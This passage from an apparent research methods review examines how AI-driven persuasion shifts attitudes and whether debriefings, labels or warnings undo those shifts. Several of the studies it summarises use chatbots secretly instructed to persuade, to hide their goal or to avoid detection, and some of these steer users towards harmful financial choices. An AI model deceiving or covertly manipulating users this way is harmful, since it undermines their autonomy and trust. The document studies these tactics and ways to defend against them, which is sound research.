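Hall, Strandberg and colleagues used a similar method during the 2010 Swedish election campaign for *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They covertly replaced the answers of 113 voters on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and left the answers of 47 others unchanged. Voters whose answers were altered corrected 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 percent of them accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved about 16 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points among the others. This shift in voting intentions may not generalize. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no such change when they ran a version in Argentina for *A massive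 experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), and people were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people in Lund, a tablet moved two of each participant's answers across the midpoint of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the side the tablet had moved them to. Among unaltered answers, 12 and 17 percent had crossed the midpoint.

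Those comparisons exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been unsure about. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even the ones people corrected. By that measure, the false feedback shifted attitudes by about 12 to 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and the shift was still about 5 to 7 points a week later.

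Strandberg and colleagues also report that the change was considerably larger when people had to give reasons for the false answer. Among the altered answers that people accepted, giving reasons added about 10 points. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the accepted answers in the two groups are not directly comparable. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. It is still prudent to ask people to explain their view only after they have rated it, since explaining it could change the rating.

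To find out whether Joan keeps her new attitude, researchers should ask her the question again without showing her what she said before.

### Three kinds of awareness

A person can know that an AI was biased without knowing which side it favoured. She can also know both and still believe that the AI had no effect on her. The table gives a question for each kind of awareness.

| What the person may be aware of | Question | What researchers can check it against |
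|---|---|---|
| The AI was biased | "Did the assistant treat both sides evenly, or did it favour one?" | Answers from people who used a balanced assistant |
| The direction of the bias | "Which side did it favour: for the charge, or against it?" | The hidden instruction |
| Its effect on her | "Without the assistant, would your support now be lower, higher or the same?" | The average shift in her arm, but not her own shift |

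Some correct answers to the direction question are lucky guesses. If 60 percent name the right side and everyone who doesn't know picks a side at random, only 20 percent know the answer, because half of the other 80 percent guess correctly. However, guesses may not be random. Opponents of the charge are more likely to feel that an assistant is against them, and they will be right whenever it favours the charge.

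Researchers sometimes infer whether people noticed an attempt to influence them from their answers to other questions, which is risky. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI agent, and two versions of the agent were instructed to steer them towards harmful options. In the financial scenarios, 87 and 79 percent of the people who used these versions called them helpful, which the paper takes as a sign that most were unaware of the manipulation. But people can find an agent helpful and still know that it is trying to influence them. In the same scenarios, 13 and 29 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, while nobody with the neutral agent did. A direct question would probably have elicited more of these reports.

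Direct questions about influence can reveal what a study is testing, so their order matters. After their survey in the park, Hall and colleagues first asked what people thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed odd, and only then revealed the trick and asked whether they had suspected it. They expected too many people to say yes to the last question, because people may not want to admit that they were fooled. In an AI experiment, the attitude questions and any petition should come first, followed by an open question about the purpose of the study and then the table's three questions on bias, direction and effect, in that order. Both arms need to answer these three questions, because being asked whether an assistant was biased could by itself make people reconsider what they wrote with it.

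## Telling participants about the influence and measuring again

Joan rates the congestion charge at 60 after writing with the slanted assistant. Researchers then tell her that the assistant's operator had set it to suggest sentences in favour of the charge, and ask her to rate the charge again. They say nothing about the charge itself, so if she returns to 50, she is reacting to how her view came about and does not endorse a view formed that way.

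If she stays at 60, the result is harder to interpret. She may have thought about the slant and decided that the sentences were right anyway. She may also have skimmed the message, or stuck to an answer she had just given.

After the debriefing, a sensible person might well move only part of the way back to their original view. Suppose the assistant gave Joan ten sentences for the charge and none against. While she thought the assistant was neutral, the imbalance gave her a reason to think the case for the charge was stronger. She loses that reason when she learns that the assistant would have favoured the charge whatever the facts were. But the debriefing doesn't change whether the sentences are true, and some may contain good reasons for the charge. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who understood the debriefing would return all the way to 50.

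### What to tell people, and when

| Message | When Joan gets it | What it might say |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Before writing | This assistant may favour one side. |
| Disclosure during the exposure | While writing | A tag beside a suggestion: chosen to support the charge. |
| Factual debriefing | After rating the charge | We set the assistant to suggest sentences in favour of the charge. |
| Corrective debriefing | After rating the charge | The same, plus the case against the charge. |
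| Process debriefing | After rating the charge | The same facts, plus an explanation of why people often keep an impression after its basis has gone. |

Warning participants about the AI's influence or disclosing it during the exposure may change what they write and how closely they read the suggestions. Experiments that do this measure how far an AI shifts the attitudes of people who know what it is doing. A debriefing comes after the exposure and can't affect it, so researchers can use one to test an attitude that has already formed.

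The factual debriefing is the best test of endorsement because it adds no arguments about the charge. The corrections used by Costello and colleagues did add arguments, and they pushed belief in conspiracy theories below its starting point. Researchers must still correct anything false the AI told participants, but they can do so after giving the factual debriefing and measuring the attitude.

### Keeping a book or taking a dollar

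Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a debriefing on a choice with real stakes. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a Kindle title from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the rest on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 percent of the time.

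Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one arm, the chatbot also showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In three others, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three arms added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another told the chatbot to avoid detection.

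After picking a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
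| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chatbot avoiding detection | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page. Only 22.3 percent of those who used it without labels reported noticing any bias. The neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from the search page, so the persuasion mattered much more than the chat format.

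The debriefing slightly changed people's choices between the book and the dollar in all four chatbot arms, although the researchers had predicted no effect. In the persuasion arm without labels, 26 of 404 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched the other way. In the search arm, 10 of 402 switched to the dollar and 5 to the book.

### How much of the drop comes from learning about the influence

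Some people will change their answer when researchers offer them the same choice twice. The search arm's drop of 1.2 points is an estimate of this effect, although its participants also learned that the page had favoured sponsored books. Subtracting it from the persuasion arm's drop of 5.2 points leaves 4.0 points, or about three-quarters of that drop. The approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is 0.6 to 7.4 points.

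Subtracting the neutral chatbot's 3.2 points instead leaves only 2.0, or about two-fifths, with an interval from −1.3 to 5.3. Some of the neutral chatbot's users also gave up their book, even though it had hardly affected which books people chose. The data therefore can't show whether people minded the persuasion itself or only learning that a chatbot they had trusted was serving sponsors.

The labelled arm is harder to explain. Its participants already knew that the chatbot would promote some books, so the debriefing should have told them less that was new, but they reacted just as strongly. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the full debriefing made people see the chatbot's descriptions as persuasion, which the labels had not done. This is plausible because only 39.9 percent of the labelled arm reported noticing any bias. But the drop could also be a reaction to learning that they had taken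 part in a study of manipulation, which everyone in the chatbot arms heard regardless of what they already knew. The comparison is also less secure because the researchers ran the labelled arm in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January.

Whatever its cause, the drop does not measure how much of the chatbot's influence people rejected. The chatbot influenced which book people chose, while the keep-or-cash question measures whether they value that book at more than a dollar. A reader steered to a sponsored thriller may prefer it to a dollar and keep it, yet wish she had picked another book. Before the debriefing, the share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the arms, so this measure showed no clear shift for the debriefing to remove.

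Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely sustained their choices after learning about the persuasion. This is true of the minority who had kept their book, but about 62 percent of the persuasion arm had taken a dollar instead before the debriefing, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and so had no book to give up. The published results also don't separate people who kept a sponsored book from people who kept another one. If both groups gave up their books at the same rate, irritation with the study would explain this better than second thoughts about the recommendation.

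A better test would let people choose again from all the books they had seen, with the sponsored ones marked. If the share choosing a sponsored book then fell from 61 to 45 percent in the persuasion arm and from 22 to 20 percent in the search arm, the gap would shrink from 39 points to 25. The withdrawn share would be 14/39, or about 36 percent. Some readers avoid sponsored products on principle, but they would do so in both arms.

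### Telling people before or during the conversation

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people that a chatbot is AI protects them. The study ran in late July 2026, a week before a European rule requiring such notices took effect. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All participants used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group got no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its goal.

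Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with disclosure of the intent. The label did not reduce the shift, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards, but it gave them almost no new information because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

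Disclosing the intent halved the shift without making people disengage. Participants who received the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who didn't (3.4 against 3.0), counterargued more, and found the conversation more manipulative. The disclosure reduced the shift even though the researchers had introduced the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people apparently need more than a hint that someone has an interest in persuading them.

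For judging endorsement, this design is closer than a debriefing to Christman's test of whether a person would have resisted the influence if she had attended to it. Researchers can randomly assign other people to see the instructions first, though they can't rerun Joan's session with the instructions on her screen. On this reading, if people had known about the instructions, they would have resisted about half of the shift that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr produced. The fraction is approximate because the study had no group that discussed another subject. A disclosure could also make people reject arguments they would have accepted from anyone else, and that resistance isn't a considered judgment about the influence.

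In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a much vaguer message can work. Before the conversation, they warned some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 60). The warnings did not significantly affect trust in generative AI in general.

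In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or two, but most of the reduction seems to come from knowing that the AI might be trying to persuade them.

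The 48 percent figure may understate how much of the persuasion the warning stopped. The model usually argued against people's starting position, so part of the change was probably the drift of high and low answers towards the middle. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the change is not a clean measure of persuasion. If attitudes change by 8 points, 2 of them through drift, a warning that removes 4 points has removed half of the total change but two-thirds of the persuasion. The randomized comparison between warned and unwarned participants is still sound.

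Telling people about the influence during the exposure reduced the shift in belief the most. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking high risks with their money. For about half of them, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply and let users open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. Belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the tags and 3.3 points with them.

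The tags were unusually reliable because the software took them from the chatbot's plan, in which it named its tactic before writing. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human judges. Researchers can take tags from the plan when they control the chatbot, but they can't assume that this would be possible with a commercial product.

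### Why some warnings fail

The AI label probably failed because people already knew the information in it. That doesn't explain why the warnings about the slanted writing assistant failed, since most of its users had not noticed the slant. The setting may be part of the reason. People talking to a chatbot can answer back, and those who knew its instructions did so more. A writing assistant's suggestions continue the writer's own sentences, so she may not see them as arguments to answer.

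The persuasive chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' study made the sponsored book sound appealing, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them with little enthusiasm. Downplaying the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored book did, although this evidence is correlational because the models adapted their tactics to each customer. Shoppers can see from a "Sponsored" label which book the chatbot is promoting, but not that the other four may be better than they sound.

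The label may have partly worked. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with it, and the confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, includes reductions of up to 15.2 points. The persuasive chatbot had raised sponsored choices by 38.8 points over the search page, so the label could have removed more than a third of that increase or none of it.

The wording of a warning can matter even when the information is the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified tissue samples from imaginary patients by the colour of most of their cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They then classified 25 more samples without it. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its mistakes less, and picked up less of its bias, than those who had read that it was correct 80 percent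 of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same warning to users of a chatbot and users of a writing assistant on the same topic. They could also vary the warning's content. The card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim, so nobody can tell which part participants reacted to.

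Interviews that reveal the facts in stages can suggest which ones matter. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a chatbot companion called Day, without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually revealed Day's instructions and the profile it had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others became disenchanted and felt manipulated.

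Yun and colleagues had no comparison group and studied people's sense of control, not their attitudes to a policy, but an experiment could borrow their procedure. A participant might first learn that the assistant favoured one side, then which side, then the exact instruction, and finally who had paid for it. Asking for a new rating after every stage would hint that the researchers expect the rating to keep changing, so it would be better to randomly assign the stage at which disclosure stops and ask for one rating there.

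### Impressions that outlive their basis

A debriefing may fail to change an attitude even when the person has no good reason left to hold it. The classic demonstration is a 1975 study by the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard. They gave students pairs of suicide notes, one real and one invented, and asked which was real. An experimenter then told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly. The researchers had fixed these results in advance, regardless of the students' answers.

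The experimenter explained this to the students, who then estimated how well they had really done and how good they were at such judgments. Students who had been told they did well still rated themselves more highly than those who had been told they did badly. In a second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, and also kept their impressions of the person they had watched.

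A likely explanation is that people had found reasons for the result while they still believed it. A student who thought she had done well might have remembered that friends often confide in her, and she would still remember this after the debriefing discredited her score. Similarly, after writing that the congestion charge would clean up the air, Joan might think of her nephew's asthma, and that reason would remain after she learned about the assistant's instructions.

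The second experiment also tested a process debriefing, which described how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. It generally eliminated the students' mistaken impressions of themselves. If a shift persists after a factual debriefing, researchers can give a random half of participants a process debriefing too. If the shift disappears in that half, the factual debriefing had left an impression that people did not stand by once they understood it. The explanation has to be neutral, because telling participants that "people often fail to correct themselves" is close to asking them for a correction.

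The students' scores were meaningless, so any impression that remained was an error. Joan's reason, however, may be a good one, and her nephew really does have asthma. An attitude that survives a debriefing could therefore reflect either perseverance or endorsement, and the rating alone can't show which.

Researchers can estimate perseverance by including a claim that participants have no reason to believe once they learn the truth. Suppose a chatbot invents the bus funding that convinced Maria. Belief in the funding averages 30 in the comparison arm and 70 in the exposure arm. After everyone learns that the claim was invented, the averages are 10 and 20, so 10 points of the original 40-point difference remain, or a quarter. If a much larger fraction of the shift in support for the charge remains, perseverance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it may not be equally strong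 for beliefs and attitudes.

Smith and colleagues found something similar in how people rated the chatbot's advice. At the end of their experiment, both groups learned about the hidden aim and rated the advice again on 7-point scales. People without the tags rated their plans to act on the advice 1.01 points higher than people with the tags before this debriefing, and 0.82 points higher after it. The difference in how biased they thought the advice was shrank much more, from 1.25 points to 0.57. People who learned the truth late came to see the bias but still planned to use the advice. They had also received less detailed information than people who saw every tactic tagged, so timing may not be the only cause. The researchers did not measure the belief itself again after the debriefing.

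Another way to find out whether timing matters is to tell one group about the influence before the exposure, tell another after it, and leave a third uninformed until the last measurement. If the shift is 12 points in the uninformed group, 6 in the group told before and 10 in the group told after, the 4-point difference between the two informed groups is troubling, because people would have resisted that part of the shift if they had known in time but kept it when they found out afterward.

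### Other reasons for changing back or staying put

The table lists other explanations for what people do after a debriefing, with a way to check each.

| What people do | Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Go back | They resent the operator | Ask about another policy that the operator supports and the AI never mentioned |
| Go back | They think the researchers want them to | Tell random groups that the researchers expect more or less support, and compare |
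| Go back | The debriefing gave them new arguments | Keep arguments out of it, and give it to the comparison arm too |
| Stay put | They have forgotten their old view | Remind a random half in both arms of their earlier answer |
| Stay put | They want to look consistent | Ask a random half for their first rating only after the debriefing |
| Stay put | They did not read or believe the debriefing | Ask what the AI was set up to do, and whether they believe it |

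Resentment can lower Joan's support for the charge even if she hasn't reconsidered the charge itself. If she also turns against an unrelated policy that the same operator supports, her anger is probably affecting her answers. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop in kept books as a reaction against manipulation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the intent raised anger by a statistically insignificant 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, and average anger stayed below 2. But people rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They seem to have disapproved without getting very angry, but they learned about the persuasion in advance, and finding out afterwards may feel worse.

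New arguments are hard to exclude, because someone who learns that an assistant favoured one side may immediately wonder what the other side would say. That is a sensible response to the disclosure and should count as part of the test. Arguments that researchers supply should not count, because they would move people regardless of how they had formed their view.

Forgetting matters because Joan can't return to 50 if she believes she has always been at 60. But reminding her of her old rating may pull her towards it, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest, even if she never held it very firmly. So only a random half of participants should get the reminder. If it lowers ratings more in the exposure arm than in the comparison arm, some of the shift probably lasted because participants had forgotten their earlier ratings.

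Participants' desire to be consistent is easier to deal with. Someone who clicked 60 two minutes ago may feel foolish clicking 50 now, so half the sample can give their first rating after the debriefing, when they have no earlier answer to match. If the exposure and comparison arms differ by 5 points among people who answered twice and 3 among people who answered once, giving the earlier rating may have preserved 2 points. Each of these differences is estimated less precisely because it uses only half the sample.

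The main analysis should keep everyone, including people who fail a check on whether they read the debriefing and people who leave the study. Dropping those who fail the check would undo the randomization, since the people who pay attention to a message about a biased AI may differ between the arms. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 11.6 percent of those who got the specific warning did not finish, compared with 7.9 percent of those who got no warning. The difference could be chance, but if a message drives away the people it annoys, those who remain will be more tolerant of the influence than the original sample.

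### Debriefing the comparison arm

A debriefing can change the attitudes of people who never used the AI. Suppose the exposure and comparison arms both start at an average of 50, and after the exposure they average 60 and 54. Researchers then give everyone a corrective debriefing with arguments against the charge, and the averages fall to 50 and 46. The difference between the arms has shrunk only from 6 points to 4, so two-thirds of the AI's effect remains. Someone who looked only at the exposure arm would see it back at its starting point and wrongly conclude that the effect was gone. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues collected ratings after the debriefing only from the arm they had misled, so they could not make this comparison.

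Even a debriefing without arguments can have such an effect. People may become suspicious of a policy when they hear that someone built an AI to promote it, or they may give a different answer because researchers asked again. Both arms therefore need the same information at the same point, followed by the same questions.

Researchers can't tell both arms exactly the same thing, because they shouldn't tell people in the comparison arm that a slanted AI influenced them. They can describe the whole experiment to everyone, including the instruction that the slanted assistant followed, and add one sentence saying which version the reader had used. The two arms then differ only in whether the influence applied to them. If Joan lowers her rating by more than people who read the same description and learned that they had written alone, the description and the repeated question can't explain the difference.

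## Measuring again after weeks or months

Joan could write her post, read the debriefing and rate the charge twice within an hour. Answers that close together might reflect a passing mood, or whatever the assistant had just brought to mind. By a follow-up weeks or months later, she will have read the news, argued with her brother-in-law and paid for parking in the city centre. If the exposure arm still favours the charge more than the comparison arm does, the AI changed more than what people were thinking about that afternoon.

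However, Joan may not have learned about the assistant's instructions during those weeks. A shift can therefore fade even if people would endorse it, or last even if they would not.

Maria's shift might fade even if the chatbot was right about the bus funding and she would stand by her 60. Three months later, she has forgotten about the buses and answers 50. She hasn't rejected anything, and she would probably return to 60 if someone reminded her. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* describes a similar pattern in a study by Swire and colleagues. People who had accepted the correction of a myth drifted back towards their old beliefs, more so after longer delays and among older adults. Poorer memory of the corrections would explain both the delay and age effects.

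Reminders are one way to test for forgetting. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read a message meant to protect them against a misleading petition about climate science. They saw the petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later, and some read the protective message again on day 10. In the congestion-charge study, researchers could repeat the bus facts to a random half of each arm before the follow-up question. If support in the exposure arm returns to 60, people had probably forgotten the facts and still find them convincing. The comparison arm needs the same facts because they would also persuade people who had never heard them.

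Joan's shift might last because nobody questions it. Her friends now know her as a supporter of the charge, and she has no reason to wonder where the opinion came from. If she had learned about the operator's instructions, she would have gone back to 50. In the choice-blindness experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, part of the shift also lasted a week.

### Ten months after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI and human persuaders, has an unusually long follow-up. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, debating champions and professional canvassers. The conversations were about British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original participants,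 answered the same questions again after a median of ten months. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at one or two months.

Among the people who returned, the AI had originally shifted attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation on a neutral subject. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4).

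About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 percent of the humans' effect, but both shares are very uncertain. Dividing the ends of the AI's interval by 12.9 gives a range of 3 to 26 percent, and the humans' share could be anywhere from zero to 26 percent. These results therefore don't show that an opinion acquired from an AI lasts longer than one acquired from a person.

A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

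Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to the AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead over humans remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout. Anyone relying on the 1.9 points would also want these checks for people who had the neutral conversation. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up.

They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please researchers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 that disappeared. Some of those 11 points may have been demand effects, and others may have faded because participants forgot the AI's arguments or later heard better ones. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, so the fading is not evidence that people disowned what the AI had told them.

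It is also unclear how far the result generalizes. Costello and colleagues found that conspiracy beliefs were still weaker two months after being debunked, perhaps because the follow-up came sooner, or because people encounter fewer new arguments about past events than about policy. Testing a single conversation also can't establish the effect of repeated exposure, such as the eight weeks that Velez and colleagues tested.

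### Moral judgments that seemed to strengthen

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an effect that was larger after two weeks than at first. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scenario again. The chatbot tried to change their judgment in four of the conversations and discussed something neutral, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios again.

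When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it had argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though the strictness averages come from only 26 people. The further change over the two weeks was not statistically significant in either case, so the data are compatible with effects that held steady.

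The study used a within-person design, comparing each participant's ratings of the wrongs she discussed with her ratings of those she did not. This controls for how strict or lenient each person is, so the study needs fewer participants. But the two sets contain different wrongs, and someone who has talked herself into leniency about the four she discussed may also become more lenient about the rest. The comparison would then understate the chatbot's effect.

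A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, so drift and persuasion moved ratings in the same direction.

To check for this, the researchers split the control ratings by their starting level. The ratings that started high did not fall significantly during the session, which suggests that the immediate effect was real. They did fall over the next two weeks (p = 0.005), while ratings of the wrongs people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot held roughly steady. For leniency, the chatbot's effect therefore probably shrank over the two weeks, because the effect is the gap between the two sets of ratings, and that gap must have narrowed if only the control ratings fell. The researchers instead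 interpret the pattern as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

A larger study could avoid the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating. Drift would then affect both directions equally and cancel out when the two are compared.

### How a discredited message can regain its force

During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The difference in opinion between the two groups was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this the sleeper effect. The term now refers to a message becoming more persuasive over time because people lose track of their reason to distrust it.

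Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember the arguments but stop connecting them with the untrustworthy source. They preferred this to the simpler explanation, that people forget the source, because in later experiments people could often still name it when asked. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, suggested that the message and the reason for distrust both lose influence over time, and that the reason for distrust loses it faster when people learn it after the message. They also called the effect notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate.

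*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Agreement with a discredited message rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first measurement and a later one. It rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect, meaning a rise beyond ordinary drift. There was a relative sleeper effect, because agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the same period, while agreement with discredited messages did not fall.

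Agreement later rose by about 0.25 standard deviations when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message and had been able and motivated to think about its content, for example because it affected them personally, but it did not rise when they learned of the reason first. The rise was also larger when the discrediting had initially cancelled most of the message's effect. Agreement rose more after notes declaring the message false (0.22) than after untrustworthy sources (0.02), perhaps partly because the notes always came after the message. Many of these studies were tiny, with a median of 27 people receiving the discredited message.

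Debriefed participants fit this pattern closely. Joan learns about the slant after writing a post with the assistant's arguments in it, and if the debriefing works, it cancels most of the shift. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations is about six points on the congestion-charge scale, as much as the original shift, so she could answer 50 after the debriefing and 56 a month later. Some of that rise might be drift that the comparison arm shares.

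Joan's return to 56 would not be an endorsement, because she rejected the shift when she had the relevant fact in mind and has only stopped thinking of it since. A 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and Albarracín include, suggests a remedy. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded of the untrustworthy source just before the delayed measurement, and rose by 0.11 among people who were not. Both intervals include zero, so the result is only suggestive, but the procedure is easy to copy. Researchers can ask about the charge, remind both arms of the debriefing, and ask again. The first answer measures people's current attitude, and the second shows whether they still endorse it after the reminder.

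More recent studies of false news disagree about how long a correction lasts. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed 541 Americans a series of headlines, three of which were false. Participants saw a warning before each false headline, a warning underneath it, or a correction after they had rated it. The warnings lowered belief at first. Two weeks later, when participants saw the headlines again without warnings, belief was similar and moderate in all three groups, and people judged an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true. Even warnings that came first had lost most of their advantage, contrary to what the meta-analysis would predict. But every group had learned that the headlines were false, so the study can't show how much worse people would have done without being told.

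*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) found a longer-lasting correction. Readers of an Irish news website saw invented stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that coffee protects against severe symptoms, and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, the 1,547 follow-up participants had fewer false memories of the stories and believed them less than in the original study. The stories' small effects on people's health plans had also disappeared.

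The thoroughness of the debriefing could plausibly explain the difference, though the two studies also differed in topic and delay. If it does, researchers who test endorsement with a factual debriefing about a slanted assistant should expect some of the shift to come back. Such a debriefing is short and contains no counterarguments, so it resembles Grady and colleagues' one-sentence warnings more than Greene and Murphy's debriefing. Researchers should also ask at the follow-up what participants remember about the assistant, since *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* treats recognizing an earlier correction as helping to sustain a corrected belief.

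### How long to wait and how often to ask

Even a short wait can be informative. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, researchers studying late disclosure of a source's credibility had people do 45 minutes of unrelated tasks before the test, expecting the source's immediate influence on their judgments to wear off. Earlier research cited in the moral-judgment study found that conformity to other people's opinions disappears within about three days, so a follow-up after a week would rule out mere conformity. Kumkale and Albarracín found no significant difference in sleeper effects between shorter and longer intervals, and the first delayed measurement came after 18 days on average. Two or three weeks is therefore a sensible first follow-up.

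Waiting much longer makes endorsement harder to test, because little of the shift may remain. If the six-point shift faded as much as the AI's effect did over ten months, about 0.8 points would be left. Without adjusting for baseline answers, researchers would need nearly 7,000 people in each arm to narrow the confidence interval to 0.8 points either way, and far more to measure what fraction of the remaining shift a debriefing removes. Researchers should run the main debriefing test while the shift is still large and use a distant follow-up to find out how long it lasts.

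A single follow-up also can't show how the shift changed in between. If the shift is 6 points on the first day and 2 after three months, it may have dropped to 2 within a week and stayed there, or it may still be falling steadily and about to vanish. A second follow-up would help, but every survey reminds people of the topic and of their previous answers. Researchers can limit this by randomly assigning participants to answer on the early date, the late date, or both. If people who answered on both dates differ at the end from those who answered only on the late one, the early survey affected them.

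### People who do not come back

Attrition, the loss of participants between measurements, makes estimates less precise and can bias them. In Grady and colleagues' study, 79 percent of participants returned. Greene and Murphy got follow-up responses from 1,738 of 4,228 participants, or 41 percent. The rate was low largely because many participants had not left a valid email address. Low return rates make it harder to generalize the results to everyone who took part, but the comparison between arms remains fair if the same kinds of people leave each arm.

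Even when both arms have equal return rates, the people who return may differ between them. The exposure arm might lose people whom the AI annoyed, while the comparison arm loses an equal number who found the travel chat dull. Researchers can compare the baseline answers of those who returned in each arm, and reweight the data so that returners who resemble the missing people count for more. Reweighting corrects only for recorded characteristics, and studies seldom record annoyance with the AI.

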